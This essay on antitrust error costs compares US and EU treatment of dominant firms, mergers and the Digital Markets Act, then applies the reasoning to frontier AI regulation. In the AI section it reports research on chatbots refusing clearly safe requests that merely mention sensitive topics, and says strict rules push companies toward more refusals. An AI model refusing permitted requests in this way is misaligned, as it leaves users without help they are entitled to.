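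Neelie Kroes, the EU's competition commissioner, called it "totally unacceptable" for a US official to criticize a court outside his jurisdiction, according to Voice of America's *EU Rejects Criticism of Court Decision Against Microsoft*. A week later she defended the ruling against Microsoft in the *Wall Street Journal*. In *EC Competition Commissioner Explains Microsoft Decision, Deflects U.S. Criticism*, Arden (2007) read her article as a reply to Barnett. The Commission also argued that the case was exceptional, because Microsoft was close to a monopoly, and that making products work together encourages innovation.

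The two governments disagreed less about remedies than this exchange suggests. In the same press release, Barnett's office praised its own settlement with Microsoft, partly for making the company give competitors interoperability information. The European court had even used that settlement against Microsoft, reasoning that if disclosure in America had not reduced the company's incentive to innovate, there was no obvious reason why it would do so in Europe.

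Barnett objected to the legal standard, which would outlive the case. The court had repeated that a dominant firm can harm consumers indirectly, by damaging the structure of competition, so the Commission did not have to show higher prices or worse products. Some European practitioners thought the judgment departed less from earlier law than Barnett feared. WilmerHale's *Nothing New under the Sun* called the judgment's contribution to the case law modest. The American position also changed with the administration. When Microsoft settled a later European case, about its browser, in December 2009, the Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust, Christine Varney, Issues Statement on European Commission* commended both sides.

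### Why a mistake might cost less in Europe

The EU can accept more false positives if each one does less damage or discourages fewer other firms, or if missing a harmful firm is worse than Easterbrook supposed.

EU courts say that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The Commission need not show that the firm meant any harm, and the firm may have to give up practices that smaller firms can use freely. This limits the number of firms affected by a mistake. If the Commission wrongly condemns a rebate offered by a firm with 80% of a market, a competitor with 5% can still offer the same rebate, so customers lose the benefit from only one seller.

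But Section 2 has a similar limit, and US courts usually look for a larger market share than EU courts do, so the limit cannot explain why Europe is stricter. The doctrine is more useful for deciding who should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear. Competition around a dominant firm is already weak, so restricting it further can do more harm than it would in a market with many sellers.

EU authorities also have less confidence that markets correct themselves. This mainly increases the expected harm from a false negative, which makes a false positive less harmful by comparison. Wrongly leaving a monopolist alone does harm for two years if high profits attract new competitors in that time, but for fifteen if network effects keep them out that long. The doubt about markets comes partly from the history of European industry. Deutsche Telekom, Post Danmark and Lithuanian Railways, all parties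 to leading cases, inherited their networks from the state. They had not won their customers by building something better, so a mistaken order against them would discourage less innovation.

That argument is much weaker for Microsoft, which had built Windows itself. Here the Commission relied on how narrow its order was. Competitors would learn how to connect to Windows but would still have to write their own software, so Microsoft would keep most of the reward for its investment even if the order was a mistake.

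An expert agency may also make fewer mistakes than a generalist judge or a jury. The Commission can choose its cases and collect its own evidence. In 2003, for example, it asked more than 100 organizations, which together had over 1.2 million computers, about the servers they used. A rival can complain to the Commission but cannot force it to bring a case, whereas in the United States a rival can sue on its own.

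The drawback is that the Commission investigates, accuses and decides. The court gave it considerable latitude on complex economic questions, and Microsoft had to show that the Commission's assessment was "manifestly incorrect". An agency's errors may therefore be rarer but harder to overturn. They can also last if the courts approve them. The Commission still applies the conditions for unlawful tying that the court approved in 2007.

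The last reason is that the risk of a false positive is less likely to deter useful conduct in the EU, where damages are lower. An American plaintiff who wins collects treble damages, whereas EU law limits victims to compensation for their actual loss. Suppose a harmless new contract would earn a firm €30 million, competitors would claim €60 million in losses, and there is a 20% chance that a court would wrongly side with them. With treble damages, the firm expects to lose 20% of €180 million, or €36 million, so it drops the contract. With single damages, it expects to lose €12 million and goes ahead.

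The Commission's fines can cancel this advantage. If the firm in the example also risked a fine of €100 million, its expected loss would rise to €32 million and it would drop the contract. EU fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, while US agencies that bring civil cases under Section 2 normally seek an order rather than a fine. The lack of treble damages therefore reduces the harm from European false positives mainly where the Commission imposes low fines or none.

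### Android Auto and the 2026 guidelines

EU courts have since had to decide when a company that runs a platform must let others onto it. In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel asked Google to make an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google declined, and in 2021 the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million. Google argued that the app was not shut out of any market, since drivers could use it on their phones.

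The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in February 2025 that refusing an app access to a platform like Android Auto can be an abuse even if the app survives without it. The court kept the demanding test, under which access must be indispensable, for things that a firm develops solely for its own use. Google had built Android Auto so that other companies could put apps on it. Google could still refuse if the app would endanger the platform's security or could not technically be made to work. Otherwise it had to develop what the app needed within a reasonable time, and it could ask for suitable payment.

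This distinction reflects a judgment about which errors do more harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) justify the stricter test on the ground that forcing a firm to share something it built for itself may stop others from building. A company that has already let outsiders use its platform loses less when it must admit one more. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Trinko*, where it mattered that Verizon had never shared its network by choice. A mistaken order to share could still do harm in Europe, because a developer that expects such duties may keep its next platform closed from the start.

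The Commission adopted these guidelines on 3 September 2026. They are its first on how dominant firms unlawfully exclude rivals, and they replace 2009 guidance that promoted an "effects-based" approach, as the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* explains. Under the new guidelines, the Commission must usually show that the conduct departs from fair competition, which EU lawyers call "competition on the merits", and is capable of excluding rivals. The possible effects must be "more than hypothetical", but the Commission does not have to prove actual exclusion or direct harm to consumers.

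The more often a type of conduct harms competition, the less the Commission has to prove about the particular case. Exclusive dealing, where customers must buy all or most of what they need from the dominant firm, is presumed harmful unless the firm produces good evidence to the contrary. There is no such presumption against a firm that favours its own products. The Commission looks more closely at tying when the added product is free and alternatives are easy to get, as they were with media players. This approach uses Easterbrook's reasoning from base rates but takes a more pessimistic view of what dominant firms do.

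The Commission does not have to reconstruct how the market would have looked without the conduct either. The Court of Justice confirmed in July 2026, in a case about Google's Android phone software, that the Commission may rely on a range of evidence to show that conduct caused the harm. The US and EU systems are close on this point, since the American judges in *Microsoft* also refused to let a monopolist benefit from uncertainty it had created.

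The final guidelines are more cautious than the 2024 draft. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission retreated on several of the most disputed presumptions but did not return to the more economic approach of its older guidance. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, complains that the Commission still has considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. That discretion can cause errors of its own, because a firm that can't tell which conduct is unlawful may also avoid much lawful conduct.

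### Rules set in advance

Cases under Article 102 are slow. Nearly nine years passed between Sun's complaint and the 2007 judgment, and in a market with network effects, rivals may be gone by then. The Commission can issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that hold until it reaches a decision, but it has seldom done so. In 2019, *Competition Policy for the Digital Era* proposed changing how the law handles doubt. The economist Jacques Crémer, the computer scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and the lawyer Heike Schweitzer wrote the report as advisers to the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager.

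*Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, a 2019 report for the European Commission, accepted the error-cost method but argued that digital markets had changed the relative harm from false positives and false negatives. A market that is highly concentrated, has strong network effects and is difficult to enter will not readily correct a false negative. In such markets, the report advised authorities to err towards prohibiting conduct that might harm competition, and to make the dominant firm show that its conduct benefits consumers. It did not extend this advice to all digital markets.

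The Digital Markets Act, which the EU passed in 2022, goes further. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses use to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if its turnover or market value is large enough and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow a list of rules. For example, they may not rank their own services above competitors', and they must let people remove most preinstalled apps.

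Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission does not have to define a market, prove dominance or show that a particular breach harmed anyone. A gatekeeper cannot defend itself by arguing that its conduct made the product better or cheaper. These rules reduce decision costs and false negatives but allow more false positives, because some banned conduct will be harmless in some cases. The main check on false positives comes earlier, when a company can dispute its status as a gatekeeper. In February 2024 the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing were not important enough gateways to fall under the law.

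Apple's delayed release of some features in the EU is a possible example of the harm such false positives can do. In June 2024 the company said it would hold back several features from EU customers that year, including its Apple Intelligence software, because it was not sure it could comply with the law safely. The software reached iPhones in the EU the following spring, some months after its US release. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the law, because Apple was fighting the rules and stood to gain from blaming them.

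### Is this the precautionary principle?

Some critics say that Europe has stopped weighing errors. The legal scholar Aurelien Portuese calls the Digital Markets Act "precautionary antitrust", and Manne makes a similar charge against European policy on digital markets. They are referring to the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. The EU treaties set out this principle for environmental policy. The critics argue that applying it to competition law punishes firms for harm that may never happen, leaves them to prove their innocence, and ignores the benefits that consumers lose.

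The *Microsoft* judgment gives some support to the view that EU competition law is precautionary. The court let the Commission act on a risk partly because the damage would be difficult to undo, which is the usual argument for precaution. But the same argument also fits error-cost analysis, because a harm that lasts longer does more damage and is therefore worth preventing at a lower probability. Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer reached their advice in this way, without appealing to precaution.

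EU lawyers also reply that the Commission bears the burden of proving an abuse and that the courts enforce this. The court in *Microsoft* demanded evidence that was accurate, reliable and coherent. In 2022 the same court, now called the General Court, annulled most of a decision against the chipmaker Intel, along with a fine of €1.06 billion, because the Commission had not adequately shown that Intel's rebates could exclude rivals. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024. If the courts had presumed guilt in cases of doubt, the fine would have stood. Still, Intel waited fifteen years for that result, and the annulment does not establish that the rebates were harmless.

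The reply works for Article 102, where the Commission has to show that a firm's conduct could exclude competitors and the firm can respond with its own evidence. It works less well for the Digital Markets Act, because lawmakers weighed the likely harms once, for a whole class of companies. A gatekeeper that breaks one of the Act's rules cannot avoid liability by proving that nobody was harmed.

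## Is the transatlantic contrast real, and which errors have been more common?

In January 2013 the FTC unanimously closed an investigation of Google's search practices after concluding that they were not anticompetitive. The European Commission investigated some of the same conduct. It charged Google in 2015 with favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results, fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. *Troubled Waters Between U.S. and European Antitrust* (Sokol, 2017) cites the two investigations as an example of a continuing divide. Unless conditions in the two markets differed, either the FTC's decision was a false negative or the Commission's was a false positive.

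One pair of decisions can't show which authority errs more often, and the usual comparison leaves out much of the law on both sides.

### State and national laws

Most comparisons set US federal antitrust law beside EU competition law. Wagner-von Papp thinks this is incomplete, because a firm has to obey every law that applies to it, including state antitrust laws, some of which are stricter than the federal one. For example, federal courts weigh the harms and benefits of each resale price maintenance agreement, in which a manufacturer sets the price at which shops may sell its product. Some states are more hostile to these agreements, and contract law can make them unenforceable even where federal antitrust law would accept them.

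State laws outside antitrust also restrict firms. Franchise and car-dealership laws can stop a manufacturer from reorganizing its dealers, although courts applying federal antitrust law are reluctant to interfere with such choices, even when a monopolist makes them. Some states also forbid shops from selling below cost, so a price that is lawful under federal antitrust law can still break a state law.

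Europe shows a similar pattern. Since 2004, EU countries have had to follow EU law on agreements between firms, but they may be stricter than EU law on a single firm's conduct. Some countries protect companies that depend economically on a larger partner, and unfair-trade laws prohibit other conduct that EU competition law allows.

Wagner-von Papp concludes that the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks, but accepts that EU enforcement is more interventionist than US federal enforcement. If national laws also make Europe stricter, however, counting state and national laws may not necessarily narrow the gap. His examples better support the view that neither side balances error costs consistently. A federal court may excuse a practice to avoid a false positive, and a state may ban it anyway. Comparing AI rules raises the same problem, since US states have passed AI laws too.

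### How deep do the differences go?

The economists Gregory Werden and Luke Froeb argued in 2019 that ten "hard-wired" differences make EU officials freer than US officials to act against technology companies. The lawyers Maria Coppola and Renato Nazzini replied in 2020 that the two systems had converged substantially. Werden then answered them point by point in *Antitrust and Tech*.

Much of the dispute is about procedure. An American agency that wants to impose a remedy on an unwilling company has to persuade a neutral judge, after each side has obtained documents from the other and cross-examined its experts. The European Commission makes the decision itself, and a court then reviews it. Werden and Froeb therefore thought that the burden of proof "means little" in the EU. According to Werden, Coppola and Nazzini answered that administrative systems normally work this way, that EU courts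 review the decisions, and that many American cases settle without a trial.

Werden replied that settlements reflect what each side expects to happen in court. This is a good answer, and it also applies in Europe, where Sokol observes that companies under investigation often offer concessions because they doubt that deferential courts would side with them. Procedure can therefore affect many cases that never reach a judge.

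The two pairs also disagreed about substance. Werden says American law treats any genuine product improvement as lawful competition, while EU law can easily condemn a dominant platform for favouring its own related service. Coppola and Nazzini denied that scepticism about markets guides EU enforcement, but they agreed that Americans have more faith in markets. According to Werden, they never denied that outcomes differ. The two pairs disagreed about how large the difference is and what causes it.

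One of Werden's complaints is now out of date. He wrote that Coppola and Nazzini had not identified any EU judgment focused on the soundness of the Commission's economics. Sokol had made a related point in 2017, that EU courts had overturned merger decisions for poor economic analysis but had not restrained the Commission in the same way in cases against dominant firms. The General Court did restrain the Commission in its 2022 *Intel* judgment. The court examined the Commission's calculations of whether an equally efficient chipmaker could have matched Intel's rebates without selling at a loss, and found errors.

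To block a merger, the Commission need only show that significant harm to competition is more likely than not, and the same standard applies when it allows one. This was settled in a case that began in 2016, when the Commission stopped CK Hutchison, which owned the British mobile network Three, from buying Three's competitor O2. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment and set the lower standard.

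The "strong probability" test would have done more to prevent false positives. The test that replaced it gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, and is close to the ordinary standard in American civil cases. So for mergers, the two systems differ more in who decides and what counts as harm than in how sure the decision-maker must be.

The EU position has also changed. Mini's *EU Merger Policy after the 2004 Reform* found that the Commission challenged fewer mergers after it adopted a more economic approach in 2004. It still challenged nearly all mergers that would create a monopoly or near-monopoly and almost none in markets with many competitors, so the decline was in cases between these extremes. The Commission's latest draft merger guidelines give more weight to efficiencies, the cost savings and improvements that a merger may bring. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* calls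 the draft a welcome but incomplete correction. Copenhagen Economics (2026) points out that companies would still need robust, case-specific evidence to prove such benefits.

### Judging merger decisions by share prices

Researchers have tried to count errors mostly in merger control, where an authority reviews a deal before it goes ahead. The best-known European studies use the share prices of the merging firms' competitors. A merger that mainly reduces competition raises prices across the market, so competitors profit, whereas one that mainly makes the merged firm more efficient takes business from them. A rise in competitors' share prices when the deal becomes public therefore suggests that the merger will harm consumers.

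Two deals announced on the same day in November 2009 illustrate the idea. When British Airways and Iberia agreed to merge, shares in Lufthansa and Air France-KLM beat the market by 6% and 5%. Many commentators thought the deal would weaken competition, particularly for landing slots at Heathrow. When Hewlett-Packard announced it would buy 3Com, shares in Cisco, the leading maker of networking equipment, fell 2%. Observers saw that deal as a challenge to Cisco.

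Duso, Neven and Röller (2007), in *The Political Economy of European Merger Control*, applied this test to 167 EU mergers from 1990 to 2002. They counted a false positive when the Commission blocked or modified a merger that investors expected to hurt competitors, and a false negative when it unconditionally cleared one that investors expected to benefit them. Procedure and how the Commission defined the market helped predict both errors, but lobbying did not. In a summary for VoxEU, Duso wrote that the Commission had erred "especially by allowing anti-competitive mergers", which is the opposite of what its reputation would suggest.

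A later study, *An Empirical Assessment of the 2004 EU Merger Policy Reform* (Duso, Gugler and Szücs, 2010), examined 326 mergers up to 2007 to test the reform's effect. False positives rose from 22% before the reform to 32% after it, while false negatives fell from 27% to 18%, which suggests that the Commission had become stricter.

These figures are much less impressive than they look, because they almost exactly match what the study would have found if share prices revealed nothing about harm. The Commission had modified or blocked 48% of the sampled mergers before the reform and 62% after it. If sorting mergers by share price were like tossing a coin, half of these interventions would look like false positives and half of the clearances would look like false negatives. False positives would then make up 24% of the sample before the reform and 31% after it, and false negatives 26% and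 19%.

The apparent rise in false positives may therefore have come from the choice of cases. The 2010 sample included, by design, extra mergers that the Commission had cleared with remedies (conditions such as selling part of the business). Such mergers made up 60% of the sample after the reform but only 6% of all mergers that firms notified to the Commission. A noisy test will find more false positives in a sample that contains more interventions.

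The result no longer held after a revision. Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2012) used 368 mergers and treated a merger as neutral if competitors' share prices moved by less than 3%. This time, the proportion of mergers cleared with remedies fell after the reform, from about 42% to 34%, and false positives fell significantly. The three economists had by then begun to call mismatches between the Commission and the stock market "discrepancies", which is a better name for them. The journal version, Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2013), concluded that the reform had made decisions more accurate.

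Share prices seem to contain some information about mergers. *How Effective is European Merger Control?* (Duso, Gugler and Yurtoglu, 2011) compared how shares moved when a merger became public and when the Commission decided on it. If competitors' shares rose because investors expected them to gain from the merger, a ban should reverse the rise. In a sample of 151 mergers, bans reversed about 88% of competitors' gains, which is statistically indistinguishable from a full reversal. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although the estimate rests on only about a dozen bans.

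Remedies only partly reversed the gains. This affects error counts, because a remedy against a harmful merger counts as a correct intervention even if most of the harm remains. In its own 2005 review, the Commission used interviews to assess 85 remedies. It judged 57% effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective, and could not classify the rest.

The 2011 study also found that the Commission was less likely to intervene when an American firm was involved. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the Commission targets American companies, though other researchers using similar methods have accused it of protecting European ones.

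Investors can also be wrong about a merger, or react to something else. Competitors' shares may rise because investors expect further takeovers in the industry, and a large competitor may earn too little in the affected market for its share price to move. The test would also wrongly classify a merger as harmless if a firm bought an important supplier and cut off its competitors' access to it, harming both them and consumers.

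### What mergers did to prices

Most of the American evidence comes from prices after completed mergers. In a 2015 book, the economist John Kwoka combined studies of such mergers in the US and found that most had raised prices. He concluded that the authorities had become too lenient. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, objected that a few studies from a handful of industries did not support such a general conclusion. They also criticized how Kwoka had combined the results, and he rejected their criticism.

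The evidence both sides were arguing about can reveal mainly false negatives. A blocked merger has no post-merger prices to study, so this method can't show that a ban was a false positive. Economists also have more reason to study a merger that looked troubling than a routine one. Kwoka's results are good evidence that the government allowed some harmful mergers, but they don't show how common such mergers were, or that false negatives outnumbered false positives.

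In *Assessing EU Merger Control through Compensating Efficiencies*, Affeldt, Duso and colleagues (2021) calculated how much more efficient merged firms would have to become for consumers not to lose, which they could do without observing prices. The study covered 1,014 mergers that the Commission reviewed between 1990 and 2018, affecting 12,325 markets. For many of these mergers, the necessary gains seemed too large to achieve. In an update, Affeldt, Duso and colleagues (2023) put the average gain needed at between 6% and 12%, depending on the model of competition.

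Affeldt and colleagues worry that the Commission's enforcement is too lax. Between 1990 and 2009, the Commission cleared about nine in ten notified mergers without conditions and blocked only 20 of more than 4,200. Companies in contested cases have to prove that their merger will bring efficiencies, but a routine clearance in effect assumes them. The study estimates how large those efficiencies would have to be to offset the harm to competition, not how large they were.

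The evidence from mergers therefore gives little support to the idea that EU authorities mainly make false positives. If anything, it suggests that they are too lenient, as Kwoka thinks American authorities are. But the reputations of Section 2 and Article 102 come from cases against dominant firms, where the same methods are harder to use. A merger has an announcement date on which investors can react, while exclusionary conduct may build up over years before anyone outside the firm notices it.

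### Did the Microsoft cases open the way for later firms?

Many people credit the American and European cases against Microsoft with helping Google and other internet companies grow. The legal scholar Tim Wu, for example, has argued that the American case kept Microsoft from using its control of the web browser against Google while Google was still young. If the cases did have this effect, leaving Microsoft alone would have been an extremely harmful false negative.

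Manne and Auer, in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, doubt this, partly because the remedies achieved little. In its first nine months, the European version of Windows without a media player sold 1,787 copies, compared with 35.5 million of the ordinary version. The Commission later made Microsoft offer Windows users a choice of browsers, but when Microsoft stopped showing the choice screen, the authorities didn't notice for fourteen months. Microsoft's share of the office server market stayed roughly the same after the order to disclose technical information. None of the orders stopped Microsoft from competing in mobile phones or internet search.

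They think Microsoft lost its position because people began to reach the internet in other ways. Windows computers' share of internet traffic fell from about 94% in January 2009 to about 31% eleven years later, mainly because of smartphones. Microsoft was good at selling software, but it could not match Apple's phones or Google's experience in search.

Bill Gates instead says that the antitrust case distracted Microsoft and made it lose the market for phone software. Manne and Auer answer with three points from the technology analyst Benedict Evans: Microsoft competed hard in phones before and after the iPhone appeared, many large companies with no antitrust troubles also failed there, and Google's strategy of giving away open-source software was foreign to Microsoft's culture. Gates also has an obvious incentive to blame the government.

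These arguments are fairly convincing about phones but less so about Google's early years. Google was already the leading search engine by January 2009, when nearly all internet traffic still came from Windows, so smartphones can't explain why Microsoft had not used Windows to hold Google back. Manne and Auer's other explanation, that Google was better at search, might explain it. But Netscape had also started with a strong product, and Microsoft's tactics helped drive it from the market.

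The weakness of the remedies doesn't settle the question either, because a company that has just been through a long trial may avoid aggressive tactics that no court has specifically forbidden. Manne and Auer accept that the cases may have had this effect, but say that if so, existing antitrust law works well enough and needs no reform. That is a reasonable argument against new laws, but it doesn't support bringing fewer cases, because the deterrence would have come from two governments suing Microsoft and a trial judge ordering its break-up. No one can observe how Microsoft would have treated Google without the cases.

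### What error counts leave out

Any count of errors is hard to interpret because it omits the conduct that the law deterred. Petit, in *A Theory of Antitrust Limits*, notes that a low number of cases could mean either that the law deters harmful conduct well or that enforcement has failed. The share of interventions that are mistaken can also mislead. Suppose a merger law worked so well that no firm ever proposed a harmful merger. The authority would review only harmless mergers, so any it blocked would be a false positive. Repealing the law would eliminate those errors but also allow the harmful mergers it had deterred.

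There is some evidence that bans deter harmful mergers. In the 2010 study, Duso and colleagues found that when the Commission had recently blocked a larger share of mergers, the mergers firms proposed next were less likely to be harmful. In the 2012 version, they also found that bans did not seem to discourage beneficial mergers. Both results cover the period before the 2004 reform, because the Commission blocked only two mergers between the reform and the end of 2007. Both also rely on share prices to tell harmful mergers from beneficial ones, so they have the same weakness as the error counts.

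Even a perfect count of errors would weight them all equally, but with patents a false positive may do much more harm than a false negative. A patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly, and an antitrust authority may have to decide whether the inventor has gone too far in exploiting it.

Suppose a new drug costs $20 a dose to make. At a price of $100 nobody buys it, and each $1 reduction sells one more dose. A monopolist would earn the most by charging $60 and selling 40 doses, for a profit of $1,600. Its customers would get $800 of value beyond what they paid. At $20, another 40 people would buy the drug, so the monopoly costs society the $800 of value they would have gained.

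If fear of antitrust law had stopped the firm from developing the drug, society would have lost the profit and the customers' benefit, a total of $2,400. Leaving aside the research costs the firm would have saved, the false positive would therefore cost three times as much as the false negative. The ratio is exactly three whenever demand follows a straight line and each dose costs the same to make, and it stays above about 2.7 for several other common patterns of demand. On these assumptions, an authority should accept up to three false negatives to avoid one false positive.

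This calculation assumes that a mistaken intervention prevents the invention, while a mistaken failure to intervene only keeps the price high. Suppose the monopolist also uses its patent to keep a second, unrelated drug of equal value off the market. The false negative then costs $800 for the high price and $2,400 for the missing drug, a total of $3,200, which makes it more expensive than the false positive.

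## Which reasons for the US and EU positions hold for frontier AI?

In the patent example, the false negative became the more harmful error once the monopolist could keep a second drug off the market. The general reasons for treating one error as worse than the other in antitrust also depend on facts, and many of those facts are different for frontier AI. The harms in antitrust are mostly high prices and missing products, whereas an unsafe AI model can cause accidents or help someone carry out an attack, and the victims may never have done business with the developer.

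### Who would correct a missed danger?

Easterbrook could tolerate false negatives because he expected a monopolist's profits to attract competitors. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent to that competition is pressure from customers. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), Broughel thinks companies have strong incentives to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball argues that frontier developers will depend heavily on their reputations because they hope to automate office work for large corporations. He therefore favors private certification, which he thinks might motivate developers more than the threat of a government fine.

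Customer pressure reduces some dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a developer's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. A chatbot that invents facts hurts its users, so businesses hesitate to use it for important work, and a developer that solved the problem would win customers from its competitors. Even if a regulator overlooks this fault, it can expect developers that don't fix it to lose business.

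A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is different, because most of the victims would not be customers who could switch to another developer, and the actual customers might be satisfied until the day of the attack. Because such disasters are rare, a developer that spends more on preventing them can't easily show customers that the spending reduced the risk. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples of such research included biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But the survey measured experts' opinions rather than developers' spending.

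Competition may even make this kind of danger worse. In Easterbrook's account, new competitors help to undo the court's mistake by weakening the monopolist, but in a race to release models, each new competitor gives the others another reason to cut their testing short. His premise therefore holds for faults that customers notice and dislike, but not for harm to outsiders.

A smaller disaster might still lead to a correction. Trout compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and expects it would damage the whole industry's reputation. That prospect gives developers some reason to be careful, but not enough, because the developer that causes the disaster bears only part of the damage to the others.

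### Useful and dangerous conduct

Judges worry about condemning price cuts because a predatory cut looks much like a competitive one. AI regulators have the same difficulty telling a model's harmful abilities from its useful ones. A model that finds flaws in software, as Fable 5 did, can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that restricting a model's offensive abilities may weaken its useful ones too. They also cite research in which chatbots refused clearly safe requests that merely mentioned a sensitive topic.

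Strict rules can make this problem worse. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticizes a Chinese regulation on generative AI for setting a standard that no company could meet. According to the paper, companies then protect themselves by making their chatbots refuse more questions.

The resemblance is much weaker when a regulator judges how a company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly, fails to vet employees who could sabotage critical systems, or quietly abolishes an internal check on such risks. Unlike a price cut, these lapses bring customers almost no benefit. An unnecessary order to improve security would waste money, but it would not take a useful product off the market.

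Fast releases fall in between. A developer that releases a model after two weeks of testing may be efficient or careless, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. The fear of condemning good conduct is therefore a good reason to hesitate before banning a capability, a weaker reason to tolerate short testing, and hardly any reason to tolerate poor security.

### *Trinko*'s condition

The U.S. Supreme Court was cautious in *Trinko* partly because regulators with real power were already policing Verizon. Verizon had to open its local network in a state before it could sell long-distance service there, and the FCC could later suspend or revoke that permission. When competitors complained about unfilled orders, the FCC demanded weekly reports and New York's regulator demanded daily ones.

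No US federal agency has comparable powers over the safety of AI models. The June 2026 executive order relies on developers to show the government their models voluntarily. The order against Fable 5 used export controls, which exist mainly to keep technology from foreign users. States have been more active. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. But these bills cover topics from deepfakes to rogue AI, so the total is weak evidence about whether anyone is watching frontier developers.

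Advocates of restraint reply that existing law is already adequate. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* (2023) pointed to antitrust, tort, contract and consumer protection law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, likewise thinks that the general rules judges have developed over centuries can deal with AI better than new statutes can. These laws deter some carelessness, but they mostly apply after someone has been hurt, as when a court awards damages after an attack. Verizon's regulators, by contrast, acted within months and could order it to change its conduct.

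*Trinko*'s reasoning implies that the case for caution is weaker where no safety regulator exists, because a new intervention is more likely to prevent harm that nobody else would prevent. A particular intervention may still be unwise, because *Trinko*'s condition concerns how much good it can add, and the regulator may make mistakes.

The condition also varies by field. Broughel calls a technology "born captive" if it arises in a field the government already regulates, and "born free" otherwise. A hospital's diagnostic software is born captive, so *Trinko*'s caution applies to adding a second set of rules for it. The same caution is more relevant to further European rules for developers because the EU already has its AI Act.

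### Can money repair the harm?

If a monopolist overcharges its customers by $10 million, a court can make it pay the money back. Money can also compensate for many harms from AI. According to Trout, insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most kinds of losses seen so far, such as losses from invented facts or copyright violations. But the policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

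Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought many startups would go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money if their investors did not panic. His figures were from mid-2025 or earlier, and he stressed that the startups' finances were very volatile.

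But $20 billion is an estimate of what insurers can cover, not of how much harm AI could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, considers AI that could help develop weapons as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. Even the largest companies could not pay for harm on that scale.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a $3 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected harm to society. But the developer can lose no more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it does not buy the safeguard. Treble damages would make no difference, because the developer could not pay even single damages.

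The usual argument for insurance is that companies are careless because they cannot pay for accidents. Trout came to doubt that this is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run their companies much the same way if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and that the race for customers matters more. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but this conclusion weakens the usual argument for insurance. He still proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, with an insurer that would enforce minimum precautions.

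Compensation also requires some idea of what might go wrong. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how serious it is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that regulators of frontier AI lack this knowledge, because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms. The paper makes the same point about the benefits, so the losses from false positives are also harder to estimate.

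### Courts, agencies and lasting mistakes

Scalia doubted that a "generalist antitrust court" could judge technical disputes about telephone networks. His concern does not apply directly to frontier AI, because courts would seldom decide whether to stop a release. But an agency can lack expertise too. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the US government has little technical expertise in frontier AI, and that many legislators and regulators are generalists. A government can fix this by hiring experts, which is easier than making every judge an expert.

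Easterbrook also feared that judicial mistakes would last because courts follow precedent. How long a mistake in regulating AI lasts depends on its legal form. The government lifted the order against Fable 5 after less than three weeks. A mistaken statute could last for decades, because changing it requires persuading a legislature.

Some scholars who distrust courts in antitrust want to rely on them for AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, has long warned about false positives in antitrust, yet it counts courts among the institutions that can handle misuse of AI. The two positions are compatible if judges, with evidence of a harm that has already happened, can assess it more accurately than officials can predict it. In a catastrophe, though, that evidence would come too late to help the victims.

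### The European premises

The EU fears false negatives partly because early harm to competition can become permanent. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers, from chips at the bottom through cloud computing and models to applications, and find that a few firms dominate the lower layers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing. They argue that if governments wait, the dominant firms will entrench themselves in both the economy and politics. They therefore prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases brought later.

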